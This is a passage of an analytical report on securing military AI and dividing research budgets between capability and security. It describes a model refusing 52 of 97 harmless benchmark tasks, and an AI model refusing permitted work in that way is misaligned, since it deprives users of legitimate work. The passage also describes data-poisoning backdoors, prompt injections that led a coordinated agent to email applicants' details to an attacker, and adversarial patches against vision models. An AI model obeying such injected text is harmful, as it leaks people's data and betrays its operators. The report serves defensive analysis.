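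Other parts of the argument depend on which system the military buys. RAND assumed that an enemy would rarely have the model's parameters. That is still reasonable for a model that a contractor trained in secret on classified images, but not for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Even if a contractor retrains such a model on military data, the enemy still knows its design and starting point. If the military uses a closed commercial model, the enemy can subscribe to it and study its answers, unless the supplier detects and blocks this. If the military uses a commercial drone, the enemy can buy the same product, as Xie and colleagues did.

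RAND also left out attacks that arrive through a computer network. It reasoned that an enemy who can change pixels inside a US military system has already broken in and could do something more destructive. This makes sense for a camera feed, but not for prompt injection, which needs no break-in.

RAND's confidence in multiple sensors suits some systems better than others. A printed patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar, so a force that compares several sensors is harder to deceive. But a cheap drone may have little to compare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's briefing to bidders, lists lidar, radar, thermal cameras and other sensors on the ground vehicle chosen for testing, but an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one on the drone. Extra sensors can also fail together. RAND describes the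 Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the tracking history each time.

Lastly, RAND argues that a model is easy to fix once an attack on it is discovered. In its radar experiment, simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56. RAND compares this with the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and whoever reacted faster gained the advantage. It estimates that a fix would take days to weeks to develop and the software would take hours to distribute. The weak point is discovering the attack, which RAND says depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts, since an attack that hides an object leaves the defender nothing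 to see.

The study recognised that an enemy could use decoys to overwhelm analysts with false alarms, but it did not examine this tactic. It treated attacks as a continuing concern and recommended that the Pentagon protect model parameters and training data, reproduce published attacks, and fund research on defences.

### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

RAND's scenario does not include poisoned training data, and the best-known result on poisoning came later. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger language models are harder to poison. The expectation had been that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, and so would need more documents to poison a larger model, which is trained on more text.

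Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about the same number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. One hundred such documents did not reliably create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, and the models then produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in their input. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were a far smaller share of its data, about 0.00016 per cent.

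For a defence ministry, this means a supplier cannot rely on the quantity of training data to dilute an attack. It does not show that poisoning a military model is easy. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past whatever selection and filtering the developer uses. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach and an easy one to notice. The experiment did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to omit one brigade from an intelligence summary while otherwise behaving normally. It also did not cover the largest commercial models, or show that such a backdoor would survive all the further training developers do before release.

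Hidden instructions in documents are a more immediate problem, because the attacker needs no part in the model's training. Developers have published many defences against them, and against users who try to talk a model out of its rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The researchers could see the result of each attempt and try again, which is usually impossible for an enemy who plants a web page and hopes that a US analyst's software reads it. The result is better evidence that published defences had been poorly tested than that any particular military system would fail.

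### Attacks through ordinary software

An enemy who can break into the computers around a model may not need any of these techniques. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks, if the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks.

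Bastian's briefing traces a typical battlefield system from its sensors through data storage, training and packaging to the copy that runs in the field, and marks eight places where it could be attacked. An intruder could corrupt the link between a sensor and the database, poison the stored data, or change the model directly. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

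Attacks through software flaws may have become easier in 2026. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI tools that search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

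Whether defenders gain or lose from research that finds flaws depends on how quickly they install fixes. When a friendly researcher finds a flaw and the supplier fixes it, only users who install the update become safer. Military systems may be slow to update because units need to test changes and some equipment is rarely connected to a network. For many systems, the most useful security spending may be on installing updates quickly and controlling who can alter the model file.

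### Why published success rates need care

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the research literature makes attacks look more effective than they are. The paper counts 644 works on attacks and 518 on defences among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security. In 15 other surveys that allowed a comparison, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by an average of 2.15 to 1. The gap is widest in computer vision, the field behind most military target recognition. Attack papers outnumber defence papers by 17 to 1 in the reviews' citations from ECCV, a leading vision conference.

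These counts are weak evidence of bias. Several of the most lopsided reviews are about a particular type of attack, so they naturally cite attack papers. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private, as the paper acknowledges. Its stronger point is that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it.

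A RAND team reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce others, and suspected that some published results were cherry-picked. A budget planner should therefore treat the success rate in an attack paper as roughly the best an attacker could do in that setting. Given the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the planner should be equally cautious about the success rates in defence papers.

DARPA's GARD programme, one of its two attempts to improve the evidence, produced shared software for testing defences against deceptive inputs and a collection of photographs called APRICOT. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken at various distances and angles and in different light. The patches were designed to make three detection models report objects that were not there. The researchers found it very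 hard to keep the patches working in uncontrolled settings, but some still produced the intended false detection, occasionally against a model that the attacker had not studied. These were decoy attacks, the type that RAND left for later work. GARD gave researchers a common way to compare defences, but such comparisons do not show how well a fielded weapon would withstand attack.

DARPA's SABER program is meant to find out how likely attacks on military AI are to succeed. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that earlier demonstrations mostly took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. SABER's red team instead attacks existing systems in realistic surroundings, and can combine physical tricks, adversarial machine learning, hacking and electronic warfare. In one nine-month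 exercise, it tries to reduce a self-driving ground vehicle's average speed. In another, it tries to make a drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail.

Bastian sets out a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the fraction of its normal performance that the system keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on normalised scales, and the weights θ add up to one. The team should raise R by 20 per cent over its starting level by the third experiment of each exercise and aim for 40 per cent by the fourth.

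R can rise without the attacks becoming more harmful. Suppose the three weights are equal, the red team halves the vehicle's speed, and T and C are both 0.5. R is then 2. If the team later achieves the same loss of speed with T and C at 0.3, R rises to about 2.7, an increase of 36 per cent. That would be useful to know, since an enemy is likely to use cheap and quick attacks. But for setting budgets, separate figures for speed lost, time and cost would be more useful than R.

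No results from the exercises appear to be public. BidPulsar, a website that collects contract notices, lists a SABER award to Lockheed Martin in February 2026. If the 24-month schedule began then, the exercise with the ground vehicle would last until about March 2027 and the one with the drone until the end of that year. Some of the work is classified, so the most useful findings may never be published. DARPA (2025) also told bidders that language models were outside SABER's scope, so the program will leave that gap.

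### What has happened in war

Accounts of the war in Ukraine describe many drones that missed their targets, but most of the known causes have little to do with attacks on AI. Jamming drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate, and it works just as well on a drone with no AI. Decoys such as inflatable tanks can fool people as well as models. An attack on the model itself exploits an error that a human observer would probably not make.

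Jamming has made attacks on AI models more important. A drone that has lost contact with its pilot can complete its mission only if its software can navigate and recognise the target, so an enemy gains more from learning to deceive that software as forces rely on it more to get round jamming. SABER's drone exercise uses a system of this kind, designed to keep operating without direct human control when jammed.

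The clearest public example from Ukraine began in 2023, when Russian crews started laying car tyres on the wings and bodies of parked bombers. Some observers thought the tyres were protection against small drones. In September 2024, The War Zone reported an explanation from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command: many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A person looking at the same picture still sees a bomber, so this counts as an evasion attack, and one that is very cheap and requires no mathematics. There is no public record of how often it worked or whether it made any weapon miss.

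No public account confirms that an enemy has attacked a military AI system in combat with poisoned data, a stolen model or a pattern computed to mislead it. The lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most weapons, because an attacker has good reason to keep a working method secret and the other side may not notice the attack. A crew whose drone flies past a tank can blame jamming, bad light or poor software, and if the drone is lost with its recordings, they cannot check the cause.

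## Does security cost performance?

Training an image model to resist attack usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Restricting what a language model can do with untrusted text usually reduces the number of tasks it completes. Other protections, such as controls on who can change the training data, don't reduce accuracy but take time and money. For image models, the loss of accuracy has shrunk since 2018, but it varies widely between tasks, and nearly all the measurements come from civilian benchmarks.

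### How adversarial training works

The most widely studied defence against evasion attacks is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model while they train it. For each training picture, they look for the small change that does most to mislead the model, then adjust the parameters so that the model labels the altered picture correctly. In the symbols used earlier for the fast gradient sign method, they try to solve:

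min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x′ can be any picture whose pixels all lie within ε of the original. The inner part finds the worst such picture for the current model, and the outer part finds the parameters that do best against those pictures.

Engineers cannot try every possible x′, so they approximate. A common procedure starts with a small random change to the picture. The software then takes one small step of the fast gradient sign method and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. It repeats these two operations ten times before adjusting the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step under this procedure takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

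A ninefold increase in training cost can still be affordable if the original cost is small. The researchers' best model learned from 300 million artificial pictures and took more than 10²¹ operations to train. At the chip speed they assume, 10²¹ operations would take one high-end AI chip about a month, which any defence ministry could afford. But those pictures imitated CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide, and one frame of high-definition video has about 2,000 times as many pixels as one of those photographs. For a large language model, which is already very expensive to train, a ninefold increase would be hard to justify.

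A supplier might pay this cost once on behalf of many customers. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that resistance to attack learned in a model's initial training can carry over to new tasks without further adversarial training, and suggests that developers could recover the expense through licences. The result concerns a much simplified model and artificial data, so a ministry could not yet expect a supplier to meet a contract requirement that resistance carry over in this way.

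### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some tasks no amount of data or computing can produce a classifier that is both very accurate and very hard to fool. The proof uses a task with two possible labels, in which each example contains one strong clue, which matches the correct label with probability p, and many faint clues, each only slightly better than a coin toss. A classifier that averages the faint clues can be right more than 99 per cent of the time. However, an attacker who can shift every clue by a small amount can reverse all the faint clues at once, though not the strong one.

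If a classifier's accuracy on this task is at least 1 − δ, then:

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, accuracy under attack is at most 19 per cent. Suppose there are 100 examples and the strong clue is wrong in 5 of them. A classifier that makes only one mistake must get at least 4 of those 5 right, so when the clues disagree it must follow the faint ones at least four times in five. The attacker then reverses the faint clues. In the 95 examples where the strong clue is right, the clues now disagree and the classifier still follows the faint ones at least four times in five, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95 right, which is 19. In the other 5 examples, both kinds of clue now point to the wrong answer.

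A classifier that ignores the faint clues scores 95 per cent whether or not anyone attacks it. In this task, giving up 4 points of ordinary accuracy raises accuracy under attack from at most 19 per cent to 95 per cent. The theorem shows that security can unavoidably reduce ordinary accuracy, but the reduction in its example is small.

Real pictures may not have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four public image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack in experiments changes each pixel by at most 0.031. In a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after the researchers removed three faulty examples out of 73,257.

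These distances matter because a classifier could, in principle, assign each picture to the class with the nearest example. If the gap between classes is more than twice the size of the attack, no permitted change can bring a picture closer to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. They blame current training methods for the losses seen in practice, since adversarially trained models did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference.

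The two results are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a conflict exists in one constructed task, and Yang and colleagues found no sign that standard image collections force the same conflict. Neither studied military imagery. Public collections consist mostly of clear pictures of single objects, whereas a tank and a truck filmed from high altitude may each fill only a few dozen pixels and look almost alike. If so, the classes could be too close together for Yang and colleagues' result to apply. An armed force could check this by measuring the distances between classes in its own data, which would require no new model or flights.

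### How far the gap has closed

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image models, tests each one with a fixed set of strong attacks that can change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker has full knowledge of most of the models. In April 2026, its figures for CIFAR-10 included these:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
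| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best defended model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by more than 7 points in 2018 and appears to reduce it by about 1 point now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The 1-point figure understates the loss, because the best defended model is much larger than the ordinary model it is compared with. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5 per cent, so someone who could choose any model would give up nearly 6 points by using the best defended one.

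Bunzel also tried to match each defended model with an ordinary one of the same design. Where an exact match existed, the average loss was between 4 and 14 points, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 categories, it was 8.5 points. The average score of defended ImageNet models on ordinary pictures rose from 62.6 per cent in 2019 to 77.4 per cent in 2024, but the best ordinary model reaches 91 per cent. Defended models are also more vulnerable to attack on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench scores 75.2 per cent on ordinary pictures and 42.7 per cent under attack.

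More computing alone will not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, and that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to get there, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. People also score about 90 per cent on these attacked pictures, because in about a tenth of cases the attack changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. Since 2018, researchers have closed nearly two thirds of the gap between that year's accuracy under attack and the predicted 90 per cent limit.

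Recent work has done more to reduce the computation needed for protection than to make protection stronger. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds random noise to each picture and then smooths it with a filter that preserves sharp edges, both in training and in use. Combined with adversarial training, this method gave 74.3 per cent accuracy under the standard attack, with about 35 per cent of the training computation of the best earlier model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 90.1 per cent, 3.6 points lower than that model's. A stronger attack that accounts for the random noise reduced accuracy under attack to 73.0 per cent, so the two models offer about the same protection.

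The figures for small models matter more for a cheap drone, whose computer may not have the power or memory to run a large model. Stalder and colleagues' smallest adversarially trained model scored 87.4 per cent on ordinary pictures and 58.3 per cent under attack. With noise and filtering, it scored 86.3 and 67.2 per cent. A drone maker could therefore gain about 9 points under attack and lose about 1 point on ordinary pictures, but the small model would still score well below the large ones on both measures.

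Whether a loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often the model comes under attack. If every mistake does equal harm, then by RobustBench's figures the best defended model is a better choice than the ordinary one when an enemy has altered more than about 15 in every 1,000 pictures. The threshold rises to about 73 in 1,000 when the comparison is with the best ordinary model, assuming that it also fails completely under attack. But mistakes in war rarely do equal harm. Calling a civilian truck a tank may be far worse than missing a tank, so a defended model that more often mistakes civilian trucks for tanks could be the wrong choice even where attacks are common.

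These calculations also assume that the attacker can adjust every pixel, which someone using a printed panel cannot do. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. Stalder and colleagues trained one model with a fast version of the method and found that it resisted most attacks well but kept only 20.9 per cent accuracy against one it had not been trained on. To protect against printed panels, a programme would need to train its model on pictures of them from realistic heights, and the benchmark scores do not show how much accuracy the model would lose as a result.

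### Where protection improves performance

Adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that models trained this way on only a few examples did better on new pictures than models given standard training. The altered pictures used in adversarial training served as extra data and discouraged the models from relying on accidental details. The benefit was clear for handwritten digits and weaker for photographs, and with larger samples adversarial training lowered accuracy instead. Armed forces often have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles, so they might see the same benefit, but the experiment did not test anything similar.

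Protection can also help when conditions change. In Stalder and colleagues' tests, models protected with noise and filtering coped well with both random noise and deliberate attacks, which could be useful for a grainy camera at dusk. Random noise is a milder test than a change of season, however. One mid-sized model became slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures, from 90.1 to 90.5 per cent, while its accuracy under attack rose from 64.4 to 73.1 per cent.

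Security can also bring a useful system into service sooner, since even a system that scores well in tests contributes nothing if people are afraid to connect it to a network. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a 2026 brief for the America First Policy Institute, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue that justified worries about security are slowing US agencies' adoption of AI agents (language models that can use software tools). They cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which said such worries "hinder adoption today". The institute is an advocacy group that wants faster adoption, and its brief does not estimate how much time better security would save.

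### What protection costs language-model agents

Language models need a different defence, because an attacker can hide an instruction in any document the model reads. CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The second reads the untrusted documents but has no access to tools. An officer might ask an agent to summarise the day's intercepted messages and send the result to headquarters. An instruction hidden in one of those messages to email the files elsewhere would have no effect, because the first model never reads it and the program contains no such step.

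This design does not protect the content of the summary. The second model still reads the hidden text, which could instruct it to leave out a certain brigade, even though it could not make it send files. The officer would need another check, such as comparing the summary with the original messages.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a further weakness when several protected agents work together. In one test, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent treated the data as untrusted, but pasted a summary of it into its request to a second agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels and blocks any instruction that contains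 text from a tool.

On 112 multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent separately with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. Together, these reductions amount to about 28 fewer completed tasks. For the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points, or 16 tasks. Much of the difficulty comes from having to plan every step before seeing any data. More capable models appear to do this better, so the loss may continue to shrink.

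The benefit was also smaller for the strongest models. In a separate test with 949 attack attempts per model, the average success rate fell from 12.9 per cent without protection to 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and to zero with multi-CaMeL. But most of the successful attacks were on two older models. Without protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On these numbers alone, a user of GPT-5.5 would give up a noticeable share of completed work to stop attacks that already fail. The researchers warn against that conclusion, because their attacks did not adapt to each model and other tests have found successful attacks on every leading model. A military buyer would be accepting lower performance in return for a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

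In other tests, the loss of performance varied widely. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically instead of reusing a fixed list, found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most for four of five models. Progent, a defence that limits an agent's permissions, reduced it by up to 7 points. In *INFUSE* (2026), however, Progent cut the completion of ordinary tasks by 64 to 75 per cent of its original level on three of four models, and did not clearly reduce attacks. A simplified version of CaMeL was also ineffective there, although it reduced task completion less. *INFUSE* tested versions adapted to control operating-system commands, so its results do not show that the original designs are ineffective. They suggest that a defence can lose most of its value when engineers adapt it to an unfamiliar system, and that a ministry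 should measure the loss of performance on the agent it plans to use.

### Delay and false alarms

Accuracy benchmarks usually don't measure processing time, which can determine whether a military system is useful. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres during a half-second check. Some defences for image models run several randomised copies of the model and take a vote. With ten copies, a computer that could process 30 frames a second would process only three, unless the drone carried faster chips and the batteries to run them.

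Agents slow down when a second system has to approve each action. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research guide for universities, warns that checking every action beforehand can cause "prohibitive latency at scale". It proposes that only high-stakes actions should wait for approval, while other checks run in parallel or on a sample of past actions. An agent could then search a map immediately but would have to wait before changing a targeting list. This saves time only if the designers can tell in advance which actions are high-stakes.

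*CausalArmor* (2026) applies a similar idea to documents. The software estimates whether the user's request or some outside text is driving the agent's next action. It runs a slow cleaning process only if the outside text has more influence, so most harmless documents pass with little delay. Security and performance then depend on the detector, which can miss an attack or stop legitimate work.

Even a small rate of false alarms can overwhelm a busy staff. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, one of which contains an attack, and its filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The staff would receive about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and would probably start to dismiss alarms. A model's built-in caution can also make it refuse harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one benchmark. They suspect it refused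 because the benchmark resembled an attack, in which case it would refuse less often in normal use. But military material is full of deception, threats and weapons, so it could well trigger the same response. There appear to be no public figures on delays or false alarms caused by AI defences in combat.

### Protection that leaves the model alone

Access control limits who can read or replace a model's file. It doesn't change the model's answers, so it has no direct effect on accuracy. But it takes staff time, because somebody has to grant permissions, remove them when people leave and investigate unusual activity. Engineers may also have to wait for approval before fixing an urgent fault.

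Signing data protects it against later tampering. After a contractor labels a set of photographs, software calculates a short code from the files and signs it with a secret key. If anyone then changes a photograph, the code no longer matches and the training software can reject the file. The same method can protect the finished model while it is sent to a drone. A signature cannot show whether a photograph was poisoned before the contractor signed it, so the buyer still has to inspect the data and trust the person who holds the key.

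Supplier records list where a model's data, code and components came from and what changed between versions. DARPA wants such records to cover parts that other AI systems wrote, and recommends comparing each new version's behaviour with the previous version's. After a supplier discovers a backdoor, engineers can use the records to identify within hours which drones contain the affected part. Without them, they might have to examine the whole fleet. Keeping these records means more paperwork for suppliers and perhaps fewer bidders, since a small firm may not know the full history of an open-source model it uses.

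Isolated computing keeps a model on a separate network, or inside a software environment that limits which files and tools an agent can reach. Isolation reduces the damage from a break-in or a successful prompt injection. Separate hardware and administrators cost money, but the DARPA guide does not estimate the cost of isolation or of the other controls in this group.

Isolation can reduce accuracy by slowing updates. A model on a closed network may go months without new pictures while the enemy changes its camouflage. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow for such conditions and that the benefits of learning continuously from live data outweigh the risks. A system that learns continuously cannot wait for somebody to inspect and sign every new batch, and an enemy could try to poison it through the same stream of data. Signing and isolation barely affect the performance of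 a model that changes once a year, but if a model has to adapt every day, they could reduce its accuracy more than adversarial training would.

The table below summarises the measures. Its figures come from the tests described above, and entries without figures are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Threat addressed | Cost in accuracy or completed tasks | Cost in time | Cost in money |
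|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion by small changes to pixels | 4 to 14 points on average against exactly matched models | Longer training; slower use if the model is larger | About nine times the computing for each training step |
| Noise and filtering, added to adversarial training | Evasion by small changes to pixels | From a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.3 | A short delay for each picture | Low; can reduce the training bill |
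| Separating plans from untrusted text (multi-CaMeL) | Hidden instructions that trigger actions | About 25 points on average; 14 for the strongest models tested | Planning before the agent acts | Engineers to document every tool |
| Limits on an agent's permissions (Progent) | Unauthorised actions | From a few points to most completed tasks | Checks on each action | Staff to write and update rules |
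| Screening of documents | Hidden instructions | Harmless work lost to false alarms | A delay for each suspicious document | Extra computing and staff to review alarms |
| Access control | Theft and tampering | None directly | Waits for permission | Administrators and monitoring |
| Signed data and models | Tampering after signature | None directly | Checks before training and updates | Software and protection of keys |
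| Supplier records | Backdoors and unannounced changes | None directly | Slower contracts and updates | Paperwork and audits |
| Isolated computing | Break-ins, leaks and misuse of tools | None at first; more if the model becomes outdated | Slower updates and data transfers | Separate hardware and administrators |

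## How should a research budget be divided?

In principle, a defence ministry should move money from capability to security as long as the next dollar would do more good there. Under this marginal rule, the totals alone don't show whether a budget is well divided. A ministry that spends a thousand times as much on capability as on security could be dividing its money well if a few million dollars buy nearly all the protection available, or badly if one more million would prevent a large loss.

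To apply the rule, planners have to measure the benefits of capability and security work in the same unit, even though capability work helps missions succeed and security work prevents losses that might never have happened. The two also affect each other. If engineers make a drone twice as good at finding tanks, the force relies on it more and loses more when an enemy fools it, so protecting it becomes more valuable.

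### A worked example

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the security side of this calculation for a company protecting a set of information. In one version of their model, the probability that an attack succeeds is:

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)

Here z is the extra money spent on security, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and α measures how quickly spending takes effect. L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone tries one.

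Suppose that an enemy is certain to attack a military AI system once, that a successful attack would cost $500 million, that v is 0.4, and that α is 0.1 for each $1 million. With no extra spending, the expected loss is $200 million. The programme wants the smallest possible sum of expected loss and security spending, which it reaches when one more dollar of security avoids exactly one dollar of loss:

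vαL / (αz + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α = (√20 − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 34.7

The best amount to spend is therefore about $35 million. Spending that much cuts the attacker's chance of success from 40 to about 9 per cent and the expected loss to about $45 million. The first dollar reduces the expected loss by about $20, but the next dollar reduces it by only $5 after $10 million has been spent, and by about $2.20 after $20 million.

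A ministry with a fixed budget should stop adding to security spending sooner if the last dollar of capability work brings more than a dollar of military value. If that dollar brings $2 of value, security spending should stop at about $22 million, where the last dollar spent on security also avoids $2 of loss.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas including this one, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss without extra security. In the example, that limit is $74 million. For this formula the limit is 25 per cent, and the $35 million is 17 per cent.

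The 37 per cent rule does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which dropped the assumption that each dollar does less good than the one before. Willemson kept Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and still found cases where the best level of spending approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition produced cases where it approaches 100 per cent.

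Mathematicians later proved that the rule does hold if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did. Some security work fails this test because it achieves most of its value on completion. Suppose that moving a system to a closed network costs $190 million, removes the whole $200 million expected loss, and makes steady progress with each dollar. The programme should then spend the full $190 million, which is 95 per cent of the expected loss.

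Gordon and Loeb also said that their model was not intended for national assets or catastrophic losses, which excludes much of what a defence ministry protects. They assumed a decision-maker who cares only about average results. Someone who gives a rare disaster more weight than its average cost would spend more on security.

### When the enemy adapts

The formula assumes that security spending has no effect on how often anyone attacks. A real enemy can try again after a failure, or give up if success looks too unlikely. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, added an attacker who sees how well the system is protected and then chooses how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker c, a success brings a gain of G, and every attempt has the same independent chance of working. The attacker gives up entirely once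 that chance falls to:

1 − e^(−c/G)

Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "price of deterrence". Suppose the enemy in the example would gain $500 million from a success and each attempt costs it $10 million. The defender must then spend $192 million to cut the chance of success per attempt from 40 to about 2 per cent. If the defender spent only the $35 million from the simpler model, the enemy would make 16 or 17 attempts and succeed 79 per cent of the time, at an expected cost of $393 million.

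| Assumed enemy | Best security spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to make one attempt | $35 million | $45 million |
| 10 per cent likely to make one attempt | $4 million | $14 million |
| Repeated attempts at $10 million each | $192 million | None |
| Repeated attempts at $1 million each | Nothing | $498 million |

All four rows describe the same system, so the choice depends heavily on what the ministry believes about its enemy. In the last row, deterrence would cost about $2 billion, four times the loss it would prevent, and spending less would hardly reduce the enemy's eventual success. With these figures, the defender should spend nothing if an attempt costs less than about $4 million, but if it costs slightly more, the defender should spend almost the entire $500 million at stake on full deterrence.

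Even in the case shown in the last row, the ministry has other options. It can limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by isolating the system from other networks, or make each attempt require more resources.

Ebel and Mitra's model probably exaggerates the benefit of trying again. A printed panel that fails to fool a drone once will probably fail again, so the attempts aren't independent. The defender may also notice a failed attempt and repair the weakness before the next one. But the model exposes a serious fault in any budget that treats the enemy as a random hazard, because an enemy with a cheap method and many chances can make moderate spending almost worthless.

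### The weakest link, and work that everyone needs

An adaptive enemy can also switch routes. Suppose an attack on a drone's recognition model would succeed 40 per cent of the time through the training data, 20 per cent through the contractor's network, and 10 per cent through an employee. An enemy who can compare the three will choose the training data. Halving the network risk would leave the enemy's best chance at 40 per cent, while halving the data risk would cut it to 20 per cent. The data and the network would then be equally vulnerable, so the programme would have to strengthen both to lower that chance further.

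Crovitz and colleagues list five weak points in how AI companies develop models: disloyal staff, poor cybersecurity, exposed data centres, careless handling of training data, and unreliable checks on finished models. They report that in 2025 a single researcher planted a backdoor in R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by changing text in public code collections that the company later used for training. Better locks on DeepSeek's data centres would not have stopped this. Military models trained only on a force's own photographs don't have this weakness, but a contractor may start from a commercial model that does.

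The weakest-link argument applies when an attacker can choose between routes, not when an attack has to get past several barriers in turn. A poisoned photograph has to pass the filter on the training data, and the backdoor it creates then has to go undetected in tests on the finished model. If the filter misses 20 per cent of poisoned photographs and the tests miss half of the resulting backdoors, 10 per cent of the attempts succeed. Halving either failure rate reduces this to 5 per cent, so the programme should improve whichever barrier costs less to improve.

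Some weak links also cost too much to strengthen. In Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, extra spending is worthwhile only if an attack would succeed between about 10 and 70 per cent of the time. A programme with such a link should remove it if it can, for instance by no longer collecting training data from public websites.

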